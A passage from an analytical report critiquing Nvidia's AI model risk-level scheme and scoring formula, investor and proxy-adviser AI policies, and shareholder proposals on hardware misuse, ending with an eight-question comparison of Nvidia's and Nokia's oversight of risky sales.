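A model that counts the people entering a shop would be at level 1. If it also recognised their faces, it would move to level 4, and the head of the business unit would have to approve it. Taking the highest score is sensible because, with an average, a harmless setting would lower the score of a model with a dangerous capability.

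The levels themselves are more questionable. Molecule discovery is at level 3, so a model that designs molecules for a drug company might not need a senior manager's approval. But such a model may also be able to design poisons, and Nvidia lists chemical and biological weapons among the main hazards of frontier models, along with cyberattacks, manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

Nvidia also allows a model to drop from level 5 to level 4 if staff test it for a well-defined use and then technically restrict it to that use. The restriction can make the model safer, but the lower level moves the decision from an independent committee to the head of a business unit, who may have revenue targets to meet. The committee should at least have to agree that the restriction works. A restriction may not last long on a model that anyone can download, and Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that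 a developer has fewer ways to reduce the risks of such models.

In the detailed assessment, engineers give each hazard a score using this formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is worth 1 to 4 points. The other four factors are each worth 0.5, 1 or 2 points, with more points for hazards that are longer-lasting, faster, or harder to detect or predict. Possible scores range from 1 to 64.

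The formula has no term for how many people would be hurt. A very small chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic gets 1 point for frequency, so even with the worst marks for everything else, it scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. A chatbot that very often misquotes its sources, with middling marks for everything else, also scores 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16. Simkin and colleagues say that comparisons between risks are more useful than the exact numbers, but here the comparison is wrong. The OECD, by contrast, counts the number of people affected as part of severity.

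Nvidia gives the example of a model that could spread disinformation. The model's score falls from 49 to 5 after the developer blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast users can send requests and adds a hidden watermark to the output. The published scale can't produce a score of 49 (the nearest is 48), so the numbers are presumably only illustrative. The first two safeguards depend on the developer running the model as a service, because someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

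Nvidia says it will stress-test frontier models using extreme but plausible scenarios. It lets engineering teams choose the safeguards for their own products because it considers it infeasible to prescribe them for so many different models. That is reasonable for a warehouse camera, but at level 5 the committee should be able to insist on a particular safeguard.

The document's definition of a frontier model could limit what the Accord requires of Nvidia. Simkin and colleagues define it as a general-purpose model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence, so a model that only equalled the best would not count. In August 2025 they stated that Nvidia was not developing any frontier models. If Nvidia used the same definition for the Accord, an auditor it hired could have no models to audit. Nvidia's own risk levels suggest a wider reading, since they put any model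 with a wide variety of undefined capabilities at level 5. Nvidia should publish a list of the models it thinks the Accord covers.

Other developers' policies are vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it examined below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because many thresholds relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

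### What investors ask for

Large investors mostly ask about boards and disclosure. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, published its expectations on AI in 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, and wants companies to manage the risks and explain how their systems work. These are sensible requests for a company with its own AI systems, but a switch maker could satisfy them by describing only the AI it uses itself, such as a customer support chatbot, without addressing how customers use its switches.

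Many funds also rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how shareholders should vote. Glass Lewis, one of the two largest, added a policy on AI for 2025. It generally does not base its recommendations on a company's AI oversight unless something has gone badly wrong. If poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders, it may recommend voting against the responsible directors. Harm to other people matters under this policy only if it also costs shareholders money, for example through a lawsuit or an export ban. ISS, the other large adviser, judges most social proposals case by case, mainly by whether they would protect or increase the shares' value.

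Shareholders can also put a proposal to a vote. In the United States the result is usually advisory, but a board that ignores a proposal with strong support risks losing support for its directors. Under rules adopted in 2020, a company can leave out a repeated proposal if it won less than 5% of the votes the first time, 15% the second time or 25% after that, so a proposal can lose heavily and still return the next year.

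Shareholder proposals about how customers use hardware are uncommon. Cisco's shareholders repeatedly rejected proposals about human rights and internet censorship in the 2000s. In 2023 investors asked Texas Instruments for a report on its efforts to trace misuse of its products, after investigators found its chips in Russian weapons. The board opposed the proposal, which won less than a third of the votes.

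Amazon, which designs AI chips and runs a cloud business, has faced more pressure. In 2019 its shareholders voted on a proposal to stop selling face recognition to governments unless the board found that the technology did not violate people's rights. It won only 2.4% of the vote, while a proposal for an independent study of the risks won 27.5%. By 2022 a proposal for a report on how Amazon checks its customers won about 40%. Investors seem much more willing to ask for information than to restrict sales, so a proposal for figures on held and refused orders would probably do better than one for a ban.

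Such shareholder proposals may now reach fewer ballots. In November 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that, until October 2026, its staff would mostly stop assessing companies' reasons for excluding proposals. Companies could then exclude a proposal with less risk of an official objection, though the shareholder could still sue.

Investors have also used a ranking of digital companies, produced by the non-profit World Benchmarking Alliance, to press them to publish AI principles. The ranking helps investors find companies that have published no principles, but not those whose principles give nobody the power to act.

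### Eight questions for two suppliers

An investor or customer can learn more by checking several suppliers' public documents against the same questions. The table does this for a chip supplier, Nvidia, and a network supplier, Nokia. The evidence for Nvidia comes from its risk assessment, the Accord and Huang's statements to Congress in December 2026. The evidence for Nokia comes from its human rights policy, its human rights web page and its assessment by the Global Network Initiative. "No" means these sources contain no evidence of the practice, though the company may still follow it.

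| Question | Nvidia | Nokia |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a policy cover harmful use by lawful customers? | Partly: it covers harm from Nvidia's own models | Yes: Nokia won't supply technology if abuse is reasonably foreseeable |
| 2. Does a board committee oversee the risk? | Partly: one should meet by 31 January 2027, but about models | Partly: a council of senior leaders oversees hard cases, but it is part of management |
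| 3. Is it clear who decides? | Partly: yes for models, less so for chip sales | Yes: the council decides difficult cases |
| 4. Must staff review risky sales? | Partly: it screens for diversion | Yes: the review is part of sales approval |
| 5. Can someone outside sales stop an order? | Yes: the general counsel stopped sales to Megaspeed | Yes: the council can refuse a sale |
| 6. Has the company explained how it handled real cases? | Partly: Huang described the Megaspeed case when senators asked | Yes: it describes five cases |
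| 7. Does an outsider examine real sales decisions? | No: the Accord's auditor will look at controls on models | Partly: an assessor reviews cases about privacy and free expression |
| 8. Does it publish how many sales it refused? | No | No |

Nokia gets five answers of "yes", two of "partly" and one of "no", while Nvidia gets one "yes", five "partly" and two "no". Nvidia's better answers mostly concern its own models or chips that might reach China. If the investor asked only about lawful buyers who use chips to do harm, most of those answers would become "no", including the fifth, because the general counsel acted on suspected diversion.

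Nokia does better largely because network equipment makers have long had to deal with government surveillance. Its lead would shrink if the questions were about dangerous AI models, because a review focused on surveillance would probably miss them.

A supplier can be a useful model without being good at everything. Ericsson would get a yes on the last question because it publishes how many sales its specialists advised against. It would get a no or a partly on the fifth because its sales organisation usually makes the final decision. A supplier starting from nothing could copy Nokia's power to refuse sales and publish the same kind of figures as Ericsson.

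The questions also help investors check whether a page that sounds like governance describes actual oversight. Nvidia's *AI Trust Center* promises "a safer, more secure, and trustworthy digital future" so that customers can develop and deploy AI with confidence. The page features Halos, a safety system for self-driving vehicles and robots. An investor assessing 50 companies might see "safety", "security" and "trust" there and give Nvidia full marks for oversight based on those words alone.

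Halos is a safety system for vehicles and may well prevent crashes, but it doesn't address any of the eight questions about chip sales. The promise on the page is to the customer who deploys the AI, but someone harmed by that customer's system would need to know who at Nvidia can act and what happened in earlier cases.

A supplier can often turn such a page into evidence by adding a sentence or two, such as "Our head of compliance can hold any order, and last year held 31, of which four never shipped." That answers the fifth and eighth questions, and an auditor could check it quickly. A page that says only "We are committed to responsible AI, and a cross-functional council guides our work" would be true even if the council had met once and decided nothing.
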